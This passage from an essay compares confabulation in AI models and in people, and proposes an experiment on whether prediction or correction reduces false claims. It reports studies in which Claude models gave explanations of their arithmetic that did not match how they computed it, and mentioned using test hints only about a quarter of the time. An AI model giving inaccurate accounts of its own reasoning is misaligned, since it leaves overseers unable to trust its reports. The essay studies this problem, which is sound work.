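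A model's reports about its internal processing are much harder to verify. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The sum was right, but the account was a confabulation, probably based on explanations in its training text.

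Other experiments suggest that self-reports can contain some real information. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained on the same records of that behaviour, which suggests that they used information the records didn't contain. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

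Models' reports of their own reasoning are often incomplete. Another Anthropic study from 2025 gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about 25% of the time. All these models have since been replaced, and the rates may be different for newer ones.

Sensory prediction has no obvious bearing on whether a model can accurately explain its own choices, because a camera records the model's surroundings and not its computation. A robot that senses its joint positions may report more accurately whether its gripper is closed, but it wouldn't learn from those readings why it chose to close the gripper.

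People also give false accounts of their own choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected, such as liking the earrings when the person they had chosen wore none.

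The participants had a lifetime of sensory experience and a clear view of the photograph in their hand, but they didn't compare it with the choice they had made moments before. Critics can object that the faces were often similar and the choice didn't matter much, so participants had little reason to check. That explains why people miss the swap, but it also supports the idea that sensory data isn't enough unless something triggers a comparison.

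### When an expected event doesn't happen

Several influential theories describe the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input. If these theories are right, people make such predictions all their lives, as advocates of sensory prediction want AI models to do. Yet people still perceive and remember things that aren't real, and some of these errors seem to come from the predictions themselves.

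Albert Powers, Christoph Mathys and Philip Corlett demonstrated this in 2017. They repeatedly paired a visual pattern with a faint tone, then sometimes showed the pattern alone. Participants sometimes still reported hearing the tone, and people who hear voices in daily life did so more often. Using a mathematical model, the researchers attributed this to people giving too much weight to their expectations and too little to the sound reaching their ears. This resembles a VLM naming an absent frisbee because there is a dog in the picture.

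Some participants may have said yes out of habit, without hearing anything. The researchers also recorded brain activity and linked the reports to a particular circuit, so habit is less likely to be the whole explanation. But hearing a faint tone that isn't there is a perceptual hallucination, and an invented birthday may not have the same cause.

The neurologist Armin Schnider has studied patients who confabulate about facts and plans, which makes their confabulations closer to those of language models. One patient, a 58-year-old woman in hospital, insisted that she had to go home and feed her baby, although her child was over 30. She was acting on memories that had once been accurate but no longer applied.

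Schnider proposes that a healthy brain registers when an expected event fails to occur and uses that signal to separate memories that apply now from those that don't. Damage to part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, can disrupt this. In experiments, patients with this damage could still form expectations but were less able to drop them when the expected outcome stopped occurring.

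Other researchers explain confabulation differently, for example as a failure to search memory properly or to reject implausible memories. Schnider limits his account to patients who act on their confabulations and are confused about their present situation, so it doesn't cover every false memory. Applying it to AI is only an analogy, since a chatbot has no orbitofrontal cortex and no daily routine to be confused about, but the account does identify a step that can fail even when prediction works.

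A world model can fail at the same step. If a trained model wrongly predicts that a bottle will rise, the error changes nothing unless engineers have added a component that compares the prediction with the next camera frame. Without one, the software can still report that it is holding the bottle.

If correction matters more than prediction, a robot with ordinary training and a working check should make fewer false claims about the bottle than one with extensive video training and no check. Researchers could test this with four versions of a robot:

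| | No comparison with the next frame | Compares, and stops if the bottle is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No video prediction in training | A | B |
| Video prediction in training | C | D |

If prediction is enough, C should make far fewer false claims than A. If correction matters more, the largest improvements should be from A to B and from C to D. The versions without video prediction would need another source of expectations, such as a written rule that the gripper should hold something after a grasp.

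D may turn out best by more than the separate effects of prediction and checking combined. A rule about the gripper can detect that it is empty, but a predicted video also specifies where the bottle should be, how it should tilt and when it should leave the table. Comparing each of these details with the next frame can reveal a mistake that the rule would miss. Under this reading, the best argument for sensory prediction is that it supplies detailed expectations that can be checked against the world within a fraction of a second.

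Correction does require prediction, as defenders of prediction could also point out, because nothing can violate an expectation that doesn't exist. But the expectation doesn't have to be sensory. A chatbot about to give 3 July as someone's birthday could predict that a search will find a page with that date. If the search finds a different date, or none, the chatbot can change its answer.

A system can also be too quick to correct itself. A robot that drops a true claim because of glare on its camera is no more reliable than one that ignores the camera, and the models in HalluWorld made errors by trusting notices over what was in view. A useful check therefore has to weigh how reliable each source is. A second picture from another angle would often be enough to check a claim about the bottle, but the evidence for an obscure birthday may be a single page, with no later frame to compare it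 with.
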